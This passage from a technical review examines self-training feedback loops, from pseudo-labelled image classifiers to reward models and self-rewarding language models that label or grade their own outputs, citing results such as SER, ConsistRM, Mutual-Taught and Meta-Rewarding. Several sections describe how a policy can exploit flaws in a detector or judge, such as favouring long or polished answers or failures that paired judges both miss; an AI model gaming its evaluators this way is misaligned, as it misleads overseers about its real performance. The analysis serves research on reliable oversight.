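Suppose the network has labelled a photograph of a dog "cat". Without mixup, it trains on the same photograph with nearly the same wrong label on every pass, and can memorise the pair. With mixup, it might train on a blend of 70% dog photograph and 30% truck photograph, with the target "70% cat, 30% truck", and on a different blend in the next pass. This makes the mistake harder to memorise and discourages extreme confidence, so the next pseudo-label is less extreme. Mixup slows the feedback but doesn't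 correct the label, since the dog's part of the target is still "cat".

Mixup also improves ordinary training, so not all of its benefit comes from weaker feedback. With 500 labels, it reduced the error by 6 percentage points without pseudo-labels and by 20 points when the network trained on its own labels. Most of the larger gain therefore seems specific to pseudo-labelling. With 4,000 labels, the reductions were 3.3 and 4.2 points, so the ordinary benefit could explain most of the improvement.

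With 500 true labels among roughly 50,000 images, an average batch of 100 contains one true label and 99 pseudo-labels. Requiring at least 16 labelled images per batch gives true labels a substantial influence on every update. It would also reduce the multiplier (m + k) / m in Taori and Hashimoto's limit on drift from 100 to 6.25, but their theorem assumes new human labels in every round, whereas this network reused the same 500. With 64 labelled images per batch, the error rose to 19.40%, perhaps because the network had started to memorise the labelled images.

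How well the remedies worked also depended on the network's design. A different network with both remedies and 500 labels had an error of 29.50%. Arazo and colleagues attribute this to the network fitting wrong pseudo-labels while failing to learn the true ones properly. Randomly switching off a tenth of its units during training and varying the colours of the images reduced the error to 10.94%.

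### Errors made early

In *Training from a Better Start Point* (2022), Wen, Pizarro and Williams tested whether the timing of errors matters. They trained a classifier on its own labels, using an artificial dataset of points forming two crescents, with only two true labels per crescent. During one short window, they added labels from a clustering algorithm, which were mostly more accurate than the classifier's own early labels. The window came at the start of training, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through.

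The extra labels helped more, on average over 20 runs, when they came earlier. In ordinary training, the classifier corrected few of its wrong labels after the first 25 of 200 steps.

This may be because early mistakes become harder to correct as the classifier trains on them, or because there are more mistakes to replace at the start, so better labels help more then. Both probably contribute, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

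Wen and colleagues also tried better starting labels on CIFAR-10 with only ten true labels. Average accuracy rose from 58% to 68%, but this is weak evidence because each method was run only three times, with standard deviations of 13 and 16 points. Choosing more representative images for the ten true labels raised accuracy more, to 77%, without the better starting labels. The starting labels helped only early in training. Later, the classifier's own predictions were more accurate, so continuing to use the starting labels limited its accuracy.

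### Confidence thresholds and easy classes

In *FixMatch* (2020), the network labels a slightly altered copy of each image. If its confidence exceeds a threshold, it learns to give the same label to a heavily altered copy. Raising the threshold left fewer images to train on but lowered test error.

The pseudo-labelled set over-represents the classes that are easy to tell apart. *All Labels Are Not Created Equal* (2021) used the hidden true labels to check FixMatch class by class. Images from classes that look alike passed the confidence threshold less often than images from visually distinctive classes, and their labels that did pass were more often wrong.

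Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, found this imbalance on CIFAR-10 even though every class had the same number of images, four of them with true labels. For example, FixMatch often labelled ships as planes. The imbalance was greatest early in training but persisted later. They argue that retraining on these labels reinforces the network's bias, and that the network almost never corrects such mistakes by itself.

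Their other main experiment shows that an imbalance can exist before any retraining. They used CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images to text, to label ImageNet, a balanced image collection. CLIP had not been trained on its own labels, but it assigned more than 3,500 images to one class, about three times the true number. Raising the confidence threshold could make the imbalance worse. So without a frozen copy of the network for comparison, it isn't clear how much of FixMatch's imbalance came from retraining.

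### Networks that select data for each other

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) studied a related form of feedback in *Co-teaching*. They gave networks images, some with deliberately corrupted labels, and the networks had to select which ones to learn from rather than write the labels themselves. Networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, so an example with a small loss early in training probably has a correct label.

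A network that selects its own training examples can reinforce its mistakes. When it trains on a mislabeled example, its loss on that example falls, which makes it more likely to select the example again. In co-teaching, two networks start from different random weights, and each selects examples for the other. If network A selects a mislabeled example, network B trains on it, so the mistake does not directly lower A's loss on that example. The wrong label may also affect B less if B's earlier training taught it something different.

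On CIFAR-10, the researchers changed 45% of the labels in each class to a single other class. Co-teaching, in which two networks exchange examples, reached 72.6% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for a method in which one network selected its own examples. When half the labels were random instead, the accuracies were much closer, at 74.0% and 71.1%. This fits the theoretical point that consistent errors do more harm than random ones. On CIFAR-100, however, the gap was only two to three points for both kinds of error, so exchanging examples doesn't always help much.

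The benefit also depends on the networks staying different. *Agreement or Disagreement in Noise-tolerant Mutual Learning?* (2022) found that paired networks became more alike as training went on, and the arrangement then starts to resemble one network selecting examples for itself. *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (2019) kept the networks different by using only examples where their predictions differed, but this made training slower and less stable, according to the 2022 paper.

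*SemiReward* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2023) replaced the confidence threshold with a separate network that scores each pseudo-label, which is closer to how judges are used in agent training. This scorer first learned from true labels, using practice answers that the classifier never trained on. On three datasets of images, text and audio, it improved the quality of the final pseudo-labels by 3.1 to 3.5% over a threshold method. Later in training, the scorer also learned from a sample that mixed true labels with pseudo-labels it had approved, treating both as true. Some of its mistakes could therefore return as training data, although the true labels diluted them.

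### Where the problem stands

Pretrained models often need only a few labels to do well. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested two such models, CLIP and DINOv2, on six harder datasets. They adapted each model separately with LoRA and AdaptFormer, two methods that change only a small part of the model. The table shows average accuracy when the model learned from true labels only, from its own pseudo-labels, and from pseudo-labels pooled across all four combinations of model and method.

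| Model and method | True labels only | Own pseudo-labels | Pooled pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7% | 54.7% | 60.5% |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 55.6% | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0% | 52.9% | 61.2% |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 51.6% | 52.5% | 61.5% |

Training on a model's own labels helped little and sometimes hurt, while training on pooled labels helped in every case. This may be partly because the four models made different mistakes, but pooling can also make the labels more accurate overall, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The experiment also used only one round of pseudo-labelling and restarted from the original pretrained model, so errors could not build up over several rounds.

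The problem remains serious when true labels are very scarce. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five threshold methods on CIFAR-100. The methods' error rates ranged from 38% to 53% with one label per class, and from 21% to 32% with two.

They also examined which images FixMatch rejected halfway through training. For each of the 50,000 training images, they divided its distance from the centre of its true class by its distance from the nearest other class. A ratio near 1 meant the image was close to a boundary. The ratio averaged 1.01 for rejected images and 0.57 for accepted ones, so the threshold was discarding many images near the boundaries, where correct labels help most.

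Putting those images back was not enough. Lowering a similar method's threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 raised accuracy near the boundaries only from 33.3% to 34.2%, and reusing selected rejected images with the network's original labels increased the overall error. The researchers then trained a second network to correct the labels before reusing the images, which raised accuracy near the boundaries to 46.1%. Across all their tests, this reduced the overall error by an average of 1.5 points.

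### From a fixed pool to a moving one

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs of ships. If a classifier labels many of them as planes, the photographs remain in the pool, so a better classifier can relabel them later. A robot's policy, by contrast, produces the next pool of rollouts. If the detector rejects an unusual but successful way of putting the can in the basket, the policy may stop using it, leaving no later examples that could correct the detector.

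The findings about a single round of retraining should still apply. Once the robot has finished its 300 attempts, retraining the detector on them is much like retraining a classifier on 300 images. The detector can become more confident in its wrong labels, and including true labels in every batch should counteract this. A confidence threshold should also favour rollouts that are easy to judge. The image experiments can't show how large these effects become over several rounds, when each set of labels also changes the next set of rollouts.

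The remedies are less certain to carry over. The 500 true labels in the CIFAR-10 experiment came from the same collection as the unlabelled images, so they remained relevant throughout training. True labels from a robot's first round may not cover cans held against the rim, in which case repeating them more often won't teach the detector about that failure. Mixup can make a detector less confident, but the policy may still exploit a look-alike failure if that failure scores higher than the alternatives. It is also less obvious how to blend two robot videos or two written answers than two images.

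Unlike paired classifiers, paired detectors can be undermined by a policy trained on their combined verdicts. Even if the detectors start with different mistakes, the policy can move towards failures that both label as successes. Exchanging labels would then offer little protection, because the remaining errors would be shared.

Early errors could matter more or less for a detector than for an image classifier. An early mistake can grow through the policy's response as well as through retraining. But if the detector trains only on the latest rollouts, its earliest wrong labels disappear from the data, whereas a classifier sees the same images on every pass. Only experiments with a changing policy can show which effect is stronger.

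Those experiments also need true labels for new rollouts in every round. An image classifier can be tested on the same 10,000 photographs throughout training, but a detector could keep its score on first-round rollouts while labeling most of the current policy's failures as successes.

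## Reward models retrained on labels they supply themselves

Researchers have retrained reward models on labels the models assigned either to a fixed set of answers, as in image classification, or to the output of the agent they are training. Most language-model experiments use fixed sets. In all the work described here, the reward model and the policy are separate models, unlike in systems where a language model grades its own answers.

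### Starting from 15% of the human labels

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, trained a reward model on 15% of the labels in a dataset and let it label the rest. Their method, SER, uses a fixed set of questions with two answers each. In each loop, the reward model gives every answer a probability of being good, and SER selects pairs to train on by one of two rules:

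- **Easy pairs:** one answer scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45.
- **Hard pairs:** the two scores differ by more than 0.3, even if both answers look good or both look bad.

SER uses the first rule as long as that rule finds enough easy pairs (600 in one dataset), then switches to the second, and stops when neither rule finds enough pairs. Each loop adds its new pairs to those from earlier loops, so a wrong label can stay in the training data.

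The first rule is a weak filter. A pair scored 0.56 and 0.44 passes, even though the model barely distinguishes between the answers. The researchers also tried stricter cut-offs of 0.65 and 0.35, and of 0.75 and 0.25, but the loosest setting gave the most consistent improvement.

SER's training objective limits how hard a label can push. If the model has labelled answer A as better than answer B, the loss is

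L = max(0, Δ − (R(A) − R(B)))

where R is the score and Δ is a chosen margin. Once A's score exceeds B's by Δ, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect, unlike under the cross-entropy loss.

The table shows accuracy, the percentage of test pairs where the reward model scored the preferred answer higher. Each cell gives the seed model's accuracy, then the accuracy after SER, with the accuracy from training on all the original labels in brackets.

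| Dataset | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpful conversations) | 56.9 → 68.6 (70.5) | 56.0 → 68.1 (68.0) | 59.5 → 70.3 (71.1) |
| Summarize | 58.0 → 68.4 (68.6) | 55.8 → 65.5 (63.6) | 63.2 → 69.2 (71.3) |
| UltraFeedback | 62.5 → 74.5 (73.9) | 61.4 → 70.0 (71.3) | 66.5 → 72.7 (74.5) |
| Stack Overflow | 69.0 → 70.8 (69.0) | 68.8 → 70.1 (70.4) | 65.1 → 69.2 (68.7) |

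The average gain was 7.9 points, and in five of the twelve cases SER beat training on all the labels. (UltraFeedback's original labels came from GPT-4, not people.) Human labels were still useful. On HH-RLHF, SER reached 68.6% with 15% of them and 71.8% with 60%.

Even when a seed model is right only 57% of the time, retraining on its labels can average out its mistakes if they are mostly random. The seed models may also have been undertrained on their human labels, since 57% is close to chance. In that case, some of the gain might have come from further training on those labels.

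The first loop raised accuracy by 4.5 points on average. The second loop produced the smallest gain, and Llama 2 13B lost accuracy on UltraFeedback. The third loop switched to hard pairs, and accuracy rose again. Huang and colleagues attribute the weak second loop to the similarity of the easy pairs, which left the model little more to learn from them. Confirmation bias could also cause a drop like this, and distinguishing the two explanations would require the share of wrong pseudo-labels in each loop, not just test accuracy. The recovery in the third loop suggests that any damage was not permanent.

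The researchers then used the finished reward models to train policies. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, GPT-4 preferred the SER-trained Llama policy in 30% of comparisons and the one trained with all the human labels in 36%. For Mistral, the figures were 19% and 14%. The researchers did not have the reward model label the new policies' answers, because of the computing required. SER is therefore good evidence that a reward model can learn from its own labels on a fixed dataset, but it doesn't test what happens when the policy changes in response to those labels.

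### A proof that assumes reliable confidence

The SER paper includes a proof that the reward model's accuracy never falls from one round to the next. The proof assumes that the seed model is right more than half the time and that, in every round, the labels that pass the confidence filter are also right more than half the time.

The proof can't show that SER avoids confirmation bias, because its second assumption is that confident labels are reliable.

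The conclusion also doesn't follow from the assumptions. Suppose a reward model judges 100 pairs. In 80 of them the better answer is obvious, and the model is right and confident. In the other 20, the worse answer is long and polished. The model gets 12 of these right with low confidence and eight wrong with high confidence, so its accuracy is 92%.

The filter keeps 80 correct labels and eight wrong ones, so 91% of the kept labels are correct. But the kept labels for pairs of the second kind all favour the polished answer. If the retrained model learns this pattern, it gets all 20 of those pairs wrong and its accuracy falls to 80%. It may now be confident about all 100 pairs, in which case 80% of its confident labels are still correct. Accuracy has fallen by 12 points even though both assumptions hold in both rounds, and retraining the model on its own labels can no longer correct the error.

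The proof does not account for this because it assumes that training on mostly correct labels can only improve the model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that SER still needs a rigorous analysis.

A second theorem shows that a policy trained on the reward model will be close to the best possible one if the reward model's error is small on every possible answer. High accuracy on a fixed set of pairs does not guarantee a small error on every answer, and a policy in training tends to move towards answers that the reward model overrates.

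### Average gains and systematic mistakes

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also uses fixed datasets but filters more strictly, keeping only labels with at least 80% confidence. Its method, SSRM, relabels every unlabelled pair in each round, so an early mistake survives only if the retrained model repeats it.

The table shows how three models performed on RewardBench, a standard set of paired answers. It gives the percentage of pairs each model judged correctly before and after three rounds, with the result of training on all the true labels in brackets where available.

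| Model | True labels used | Average | Chat Hard category |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM (0.4B parameters) | None | 58.0 → 70.1 | 53.3 → 43.0 |
| Gemma 2B | One quarter | 52.4 → 62.5 (65.8) | 36.0 → 35.7 (37.5) |
| Llama 3 8B | One sixteenth | 68.8 → 84.2 (86.2) | 40.8 → 59.2 (65.4) |

PairRM had learned from human preferences before the experiment but got no true labels during it. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 40% to 89%, which accounts for most of its average gain. In the Chat Hard category, its accuracy fell to 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so what it had learned was more often misleading than helpful there.

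He and colleagues attribute the conflict to length. Longer answers tend to be better in the ordinary Chat category and shorter ones in Chat Hard, so a small model that learns to prefer long answers improves in Chat and gets worse in Chat Hard. This resembles the invented example of the polished answers, but it isn't clear that pseudo-labels caused it. Gemma did almost as badly in Chat Hard when it trained on all the true labels, so its weakness had another cause. There is no such comparison for PairRM.

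The experiment also suggests that rising confidence is not a fault in itself. Before SSRM, Gemma's probabilities understated how often it was right. Three rounds of training on rounded labels made it more confident, and its probabilities then matched its accuracy better. The same increase in confidence would presumably harm a model that was already overconfident.

A policy trained on labels from the improved Gemma model scored 2.29 on MT-Bench, compared with 1.76 for one trained on labels from the model before SSRM. As with SER, the experiment ended without feeding the policy's answers back to the reward model.

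### Checking new labels against old ones

A filter can also use a label's history. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to write a critique of two answers and then choose one. They took the comparisons from a fixed human-labelled dataset and did not use the judges to train a policy.

For each pair, the judge gives eight verdicts, each counted as +1 if it favours the second answer and −1 if it favours the first. ConsistRM averages these and adds the average of all the labels it previously gave the pair. The new label is the sign of the total:

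label = sign(average of current verdicts + average of past labels)

If the total is zero, the pair gets no label in that round. Otherwise, training rewards verdicts that match the label and penalises those that don't.

This steadies the labels, but it also favours old ones. Suppose the first three labels were all +1, and the judge now gives seven verdicts of −1 and one of +1. The current average is −0.75 and the past average is +1, so the total is +0.25 and the label stays +1. Training then penalises the seven verdicts of −1, even if they were right. If all eight verdicts were −1, the total would be zero and the pair would get no label. Changing the label to −1 would take a second unanimous round, and training makes only four passes over the data.

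The memory can therefore correct a judge that gives inconsistent answers, but not one that makes the same mistake every time, because consistent errors look the same as consistent correct answers.

In practice, most of the errors seem to have been correctable. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels, measured against the human labels, rose from 80.3% to 91.5% over 320 training steps. Removing the memory lowered the 8-billion-parameter judge's average score on five tests from 73.5 to 70.4.

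ConsistRM's judge also did better than one trained on the human labels, which scored 72.5. But ConsistRM also rewards critiques that resemble the judge's other critiques of the same pair. Without this reward, its judge scored 72.2, about the same as with human labels. The researchers still used human labels to remove pairs that the judge already got right in all eight attempts.

Nearly a tenth of the labels were still wrong late in training. When Liang and colleagues removed the wrongly labelled pairs and retrained the judge, its score fell only from 73.5 to 73.3. This suggests that the remaining wrong labels did little harm to the average score. It doesn't show what the judge could have learned from those pairs with correct labels, and those were the pairs it had most to learn from.

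Changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two answers, can expose a stable error. A judge that always favours the first answer will make the same choice in every round, but will change its choice when the answers are swapped. Liang and colleagues used this swap in testing. On two of the tests, the smaller of their main judges chose correctly in both orders 65.2% of the time on average after training on its own labels. The figure was 61.3% after training on human labels and 59.9% before any training. The swap detects only preferences for a position. It would miss a preference for long answers, because the judge would choose the same one in either order.

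### Comparisons from the agent's own behaviour

The closest early case of a full loop is *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022), which trained simulated robotic agents to walk or handle objects. A reward model learned from comparisons between short segments of the agent's past behaviour, and the agent trained on the reward model's scores. The segments came from the replay buffer, which stores the agent's experience as it trains.

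A scripted teacher that knew the true reward labelled a limited number of comparisons. The reward model labelled others itself and trained on those where its confidence exceeded 99% or 99.9%, depending on the task. Each training batch contained four unlabelled comparisons for every one the teacher had labelled, although this threshold excluded some of the unlabelled ones.

These thresholds look far stricter than SER's 55%, but the numbers aren't comparable. SURF's reward model gives a score between −1 and 1 to each moment of a segment, and its preference between two segments depends on the difference between their totals. Over 50 moments, an average difference of 0.1 adds up to 5, which gives a confidence of

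1 / (1 + e^(−5)) = 99.3%

A slight but consistent preference is therefore enough to pass a 99% threshold. In tests on a walking task, thresholds from 97% to 99.9% worked about equally well, while 95% was worse.

SURF extends PEBBLE by training the reward model on pseudo-labels, which the model supplies itself, and by cutting segments to different lengths. With 400 teacher labels, SURF learned to open a window as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. Cutting segments accounts for some of SURF's advantage, but pseudo-labels also helped on their own.

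SURF is good evidence that a reward model can train on its own labels of the agent's behaviour without spoiling the result. It had two protections that the soup-can loop lacked. The teacher kept labelling new behaviour as the agent changed, until the labelling budget ran out. The replay buffer kept older experience, so clumsy early attempts could still be used for comparison after the agent had improved.

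SURF trained three reward models and asked the teacher to label the comparisons on which they disagreed most. If all three were confidently wrong about a comparison in the same way, it was unlikely to reach the teacher and could pass the filter with the wrong label. It isn't known how often this happened, because Park and colleagues measured how well the agents performed but not how many pseudo-labels were wrong.

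*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps a pseudo-label only if a group of reward models is confident on average and its members give similar predictions. The rollouts come from a learned simulation of the environment, so both they and their labels can contain model errors. The filter should remove many uncertain labels, but not mistakes that the whole group shares.

### Labelling the newer answer as better

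In Mutual-Taught, the language-model method described earlier, many of the reward model's labels come from the rule that the policy's newer answers are better than its older ones. These labels can give the reward model information that its own judgments don't contain.

Shi and colleagues compared Mutual-Taught with repeated policy training under a frozen reward model, using GPT-4 to judge the policies' answers. The Mutual-Taught policy won 54.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 38.4% on Arena-Hard, while the policy trained with a frozen reward model won 47.2% and 34.7%. The second policy had more training data, so its lower win rates are fairly strong evidence that retraining the reward model helped.

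The standard version of Mutual-Taught trains the reward model on a mixture of pairs labelled by the original reward model and pairs in which the newer answer is labelled as better. When Shi and colleagues used only the pairs labelled by the original reward model, the policy scored 6.3 points lower on AlpacaEval and 3.5 lower on Arena-Hard than with the mixture, but the reward model's own test score showed no significant decline.

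Those losses are relative to the mixture, not to a frozen reward model. Subtracting them from Mutual-Taught's main results gives about 47.8% and 34.9%, almost the same as the results with the frozen reward model. Retraining on its own labels therefore seems to have neither helped nor harmed the reward model much, as one would expect if the labels mostly repeated what it had already learned.

In another experiment, the reward model's test score was also a poor guide to the policy's performance. Shi and colleagues tried two filters that relied more heavily on the old reward model's judgement of each pair. Both slightly improved the retrained reward model's score on RewardBench, but the policies trained with them did worse on AlpacaEval 2. A reward model can score well on a fixed test by keeping its old judgements, even when improving the policy requires new ones.

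The rule works only while the policy keeps improving. In a longer run, Shi and colleagues divided the policy's training into four stages. After each stage, the reward model compared the new policy's answers with the previous policy's:

| Stage | New policy preferred by the reward model | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

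In the fourth stage, the reward model still preferred the new policy's answers, although GPT-4's judgements showed that the policy had got worse. Training the reward model on these answers would have trained it to prefer the worse policy. Mutual-Taught avoids this by stopping when the reward model prefers the new policy less than 60% of the time. The rule worked in this single run, but a policy that exploited a serious flaw in the reward model could win well over 60% of its comparisons.

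Shi and colleagues also reset the reward model to its original weights before each retraining. This prevents mistakes from accumulating in the weights, but mistakes can still return through the labels. Their convergence proof, like SER's, assumes away the main difficulty, because it requires the pseudo-labels to be unbiased.

### When the judge and the policy agree

*SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retrains a judge on a small language model's own solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The judge scores each step of a solution, and SAPO treats the step with the largest drop in score as the probable first mistake. The language model then tries several times to finish the solution, starting just before and just after that step. If at least one attempt from a starting point reaches the known correct answer, SAPO counts the steps before that starting point as correct. It then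 corrects the judge's labels, retrains the judge on them, and trains the language model on the new judge's scores.

These labels are only partly self-supplied, since the final answers are true, but they still depend on the policy's ability. A weak policy may fail to finish a solution that was correct so far, making a sound step look wrong, and a stronger one may recover from a real mistake, making the faulty step look right.

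The "self-verification error" is the share of solutions where the judge's label doesn't match the result of this procedure. The table shows this error on school mathematics problems for judges and policies from the first and third rounds.

| Model | First judge, first policy | First judge, third policy | Third judge, third policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 58.6% | 58.7% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 60.3% | 61.5% | 54.5% |
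| Gemma 2 2B | 54.5% | 56.5% | 51.4% |

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge needs to keep up with the policy. The third judge matched the third policy better than the first judge did. But keeping the first judge while the policy changed raised the error by only 0.1 to 2 points, and on programming problems it lowered the error for two of the three models. Most of the improvement therefore came from better agreement after retraining, not from avoiding an outdated judge.

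The measure shows agreement between the judge and the policy more directly than it shows accuracy. If the policy can't finish a certain kind of correct solution, a judge that marks it wrong has a lower error than one that marks it correct. SAPO also builds each new judge from a copy of the policy, which could make the two agree more even if neither became more accurate. The true final answers do limit how far the two can go wrong together.

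Better evidence comes from a separate test in which GPT-4o marked the first mistake in each solution. The judge's accuracy on this test generally rose over the rounds, so retraining seems to have improved its accuracy and not just its agreement with the policy. A second judge was retrained using only whether each final answer was right, and its accuracy tended to peak and then decline. Both judges learned from the policy's own solutions and from true final answers, but the second got no correction for individual steps, so one late mistake could count against all the sound reasoning before it.

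## Language models that grade their own answers

A language model can write an answer and then, given different instructions, judge it. When one model does both, the policy and the judge share weights, so training one also changes the other.

### One model in both roles

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built a training loop on this idea. Each round has four steps:

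1. The model writes four answers to each new question.
2. It scores each answer from 0 to 5 using a written marking scheme. It does this three times per answer, and the average counts.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a question become a training pair, unless their scores are equal.
4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the first answer more likely relative to the second.

The updated model then writes and scores the answers for the next round.

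Before the loop started, the researchers trained the model on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of judging. Each judging example contained an answer, a short justification and a score. A version of the model wrote the justifications and scores, and the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as human raters had.

These 1,630 examples are the only data that train the judging directly. The later training pairs consist of answers, so they change the judging only as a side effect. In the soup-can loop, by contrast, the detector trains on its own verdicts. If a self-rewarding model gives a long but empty answer a score of 5, it learns to write more answers like that. It doesn't directly learn to give them 5 again, although it might do so because the same weights write and judge the answers.

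The loop depends heavily on the judging examples. When Yuan and colleagues left them out, the model gave most answers a 4, and as a result few questions produced a usable pair. Two rounds produced only 541 and 429 pairs, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the main experiment, and the answers improved much less. The wording of the marking scheme also mattered. Before training on judging, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs under the scheme they chose, and on 26.6% under a different one.

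### The original experiment

Yuan and colleagues used Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. They measured the quality of its answers with AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares them with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. They also checked its judging against human rankings held out of training.

| Training so far | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
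|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | – | 65.1% | – |
| Plus judging examples (iteration 1) | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| Plus one self-judged round (iteration 2) | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Plus a second self-judged round (iteration 3) | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model improved at both answering and judging in each self-judged round. But its largest gain in judging, 13.6 points, came earlier, from training on examples filtered by human rankings. That training left the quality of its answers about the same. The two self-judged rounds added 1.7 and 1.3 points to its judging score. The test had only about 500 pairs of answers, so chance could move each figure by nearly two points.

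The loop may have worked partly because the model was large and already judged answers fairly accurately before it started labelling its own. Yuan and colleagues suggest that its judging then improved because it became better at following instructions in general, including instructions to judge answers.

The paper describes three iterations, but the first is the model before any self-judged training, so the loop ran for only two rounds. Two rounds are too few to reveal an error that builds up slowly. In the earlier example based on Rajput and colleagues' equations, total error fell for six rounds before it began to rise.

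The judging test also used a fixed set of answers written by people. The judge could keep the same score on these while getting worse at judging the model's own answers, which more than doubled in length. GPT-4 may also have rated answers higher for being longer. The researchers compared answers to 50 questions themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and also favoured the later models. So the answers probably improved, but the win rates may exaggerate the improvement.

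A repeat with a smaller model suggests that longer answers can account for much of the apparent progress. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran three self-judged rounds on Mistral 7B Instruct. The raw win rate rose from 16.1% to 26.1% in the first round and reached 28.4% in the third. The length-corrected win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7%, then fell back to 24.0%. Over the three rounds, the average answer grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters.

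Neither experiment kept a frozen copy of the judge to label the later rounds, so neither can show whether updating the judge helped.

### Training the judge on its own judgments

The original loop trains the model's judging only at the start. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) continues that training, again without human labels. The model writes 11 judgments of the same answer, each with a justification and a score. It then acts as a "meta-judge", comparing the judgments in pairs and choosing the more accurate one in each pair. The best and worst judgments form a training pair, as the best and worst answers do.

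The researchers ran four rounds on Llama 3 8B, and four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding for comparison. In the first version, they trained the model's judging in only the first two rounds. Both versions favoured shorter answers when scores were close, which kept answer length fairly stable. The table shows the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the judge's agreement with human rankings.

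| Round | Self-rewarding: win rate | Self-rewarding: human agreement | Meta-Rewarding: win rate | Meta-Rewarding: human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 63.2% | 25.5% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 63.0% | 27.9% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 64.1% | 32.7% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 60.2% | 35.5% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 61.5% | 39.4% | 63.0% |

Meta-Rewarding produced better answers, but in both versions, agreement with human rankings peaked in the second round and ended close to where it started. In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, judging had improved steadily.

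The researchers attribute the later decline to the model's answers becoming less like the human-written ones in the test. That is plausible, because Meta-Rewarding's agreement with GPT-4 on answers from the original Llama model was higher after the fourth round (57.4%) than after the second (55.1%) or at the start (51.5%). Both tests were small, though, so changes of a few points are weak evidence either way.

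The evidence of bias is much clearer. When the meta-judge compared two judgments with different scores, it chose the higher score 63% of the time at the start and 98% after one round of training. When the scores were equal, it chose the first judgment 48% of the time at the start and 88% after that round. It also preferred longer judgments, so the researchers discarded pairs in which the winning judgment was too long.

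A preference for high scores can reinforce itself. Suppose the judge gives a mediocre answer a 3 in some judgments and a 5 in others. If the meta-judge picks the 5, training makes the judge more likely to give a 5 next time, regardless of the answer's quality. The average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 in two rounds. The researchers measured this on a fixed set of answers from the original model, so the rise came from retraining making the judge more lenient, not from better answers.

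Leniency alone doesn't necessarily spoil the labels, because the loop uses only the order of the scores, which would stay the same if every score rose by half a point. But the scale stops at 5, so good and very good answers end up with the same score. The judge partly avoided this by giving scores such as 4.75, although the marking scheme allowed only whole numbers. The researchers list the crowding near 5 as a limitation. They also report that the preference for the first judgment prevented further improvement in the third round.

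### Rankings that change between rounds

Small models are often poor at following a marking scheme. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, therefore used a score that needs no written judgment:

score = log(current model's probability of the answer) − log(starting model's probability of the answer)

An answer scores highly if training has made it more likely. DPO widens the difference between two such scores, so each training pair also trains the judge directly. The judge's preference for one answer over another is a probability. The loop rounds it to 1 or 0 to make the label, which reinforces the judge's existing preference, as in the soup-can loop.

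Wang and colleagues explain reward bias using the example of two answers of about equal quality. The judge has to prefer one, and rounding the label turns a slight preference into a certain one. The model then learns a difference that doesn't exist and uses it to label the next round, so the mistakes can accumulate.

Their remedy, CREAM, makes the labels less certain when the judge's rankings are unstable. The current model and the previous model each rank five answers to a question, which gives ten pairs. C is the share of pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all questions. The loss becomes

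C × (loss for the label) + (1 − C) × (loss for the opposite label)

This is the same as replacing a target of 1 with a target of C. If the two models agree on 80% of pairs, the target is 0.8. Training then raises a preference of 0.6 but lowers one of 0.95, so confidence can't grow without limit.

Wang and colleagues tested this on two models with about 7 billion parameters, starting from about 3,400 human-written examples. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. The external judge is a separate reward model that also had access to the correct answers.

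| Model | Source of labels | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Self-rewarding | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3 | CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3 | External judge | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Llama 2 | Self-rewarding | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Llama 2 | CREAM | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| Llama 2 | External judge | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

Ordinary self-rewarding lowered Llama 2's accuracy by more than nine points, while the external judge's labels raised it by ten. The problem was therefore the model's own labels, not the training method. But the experiment doesn't show whether the first round of training made Llama 2 a worse judge or whether its labels were poor from the start. Reusing a frozen copy of the first judge in the second round would have helped to separate these explanations.

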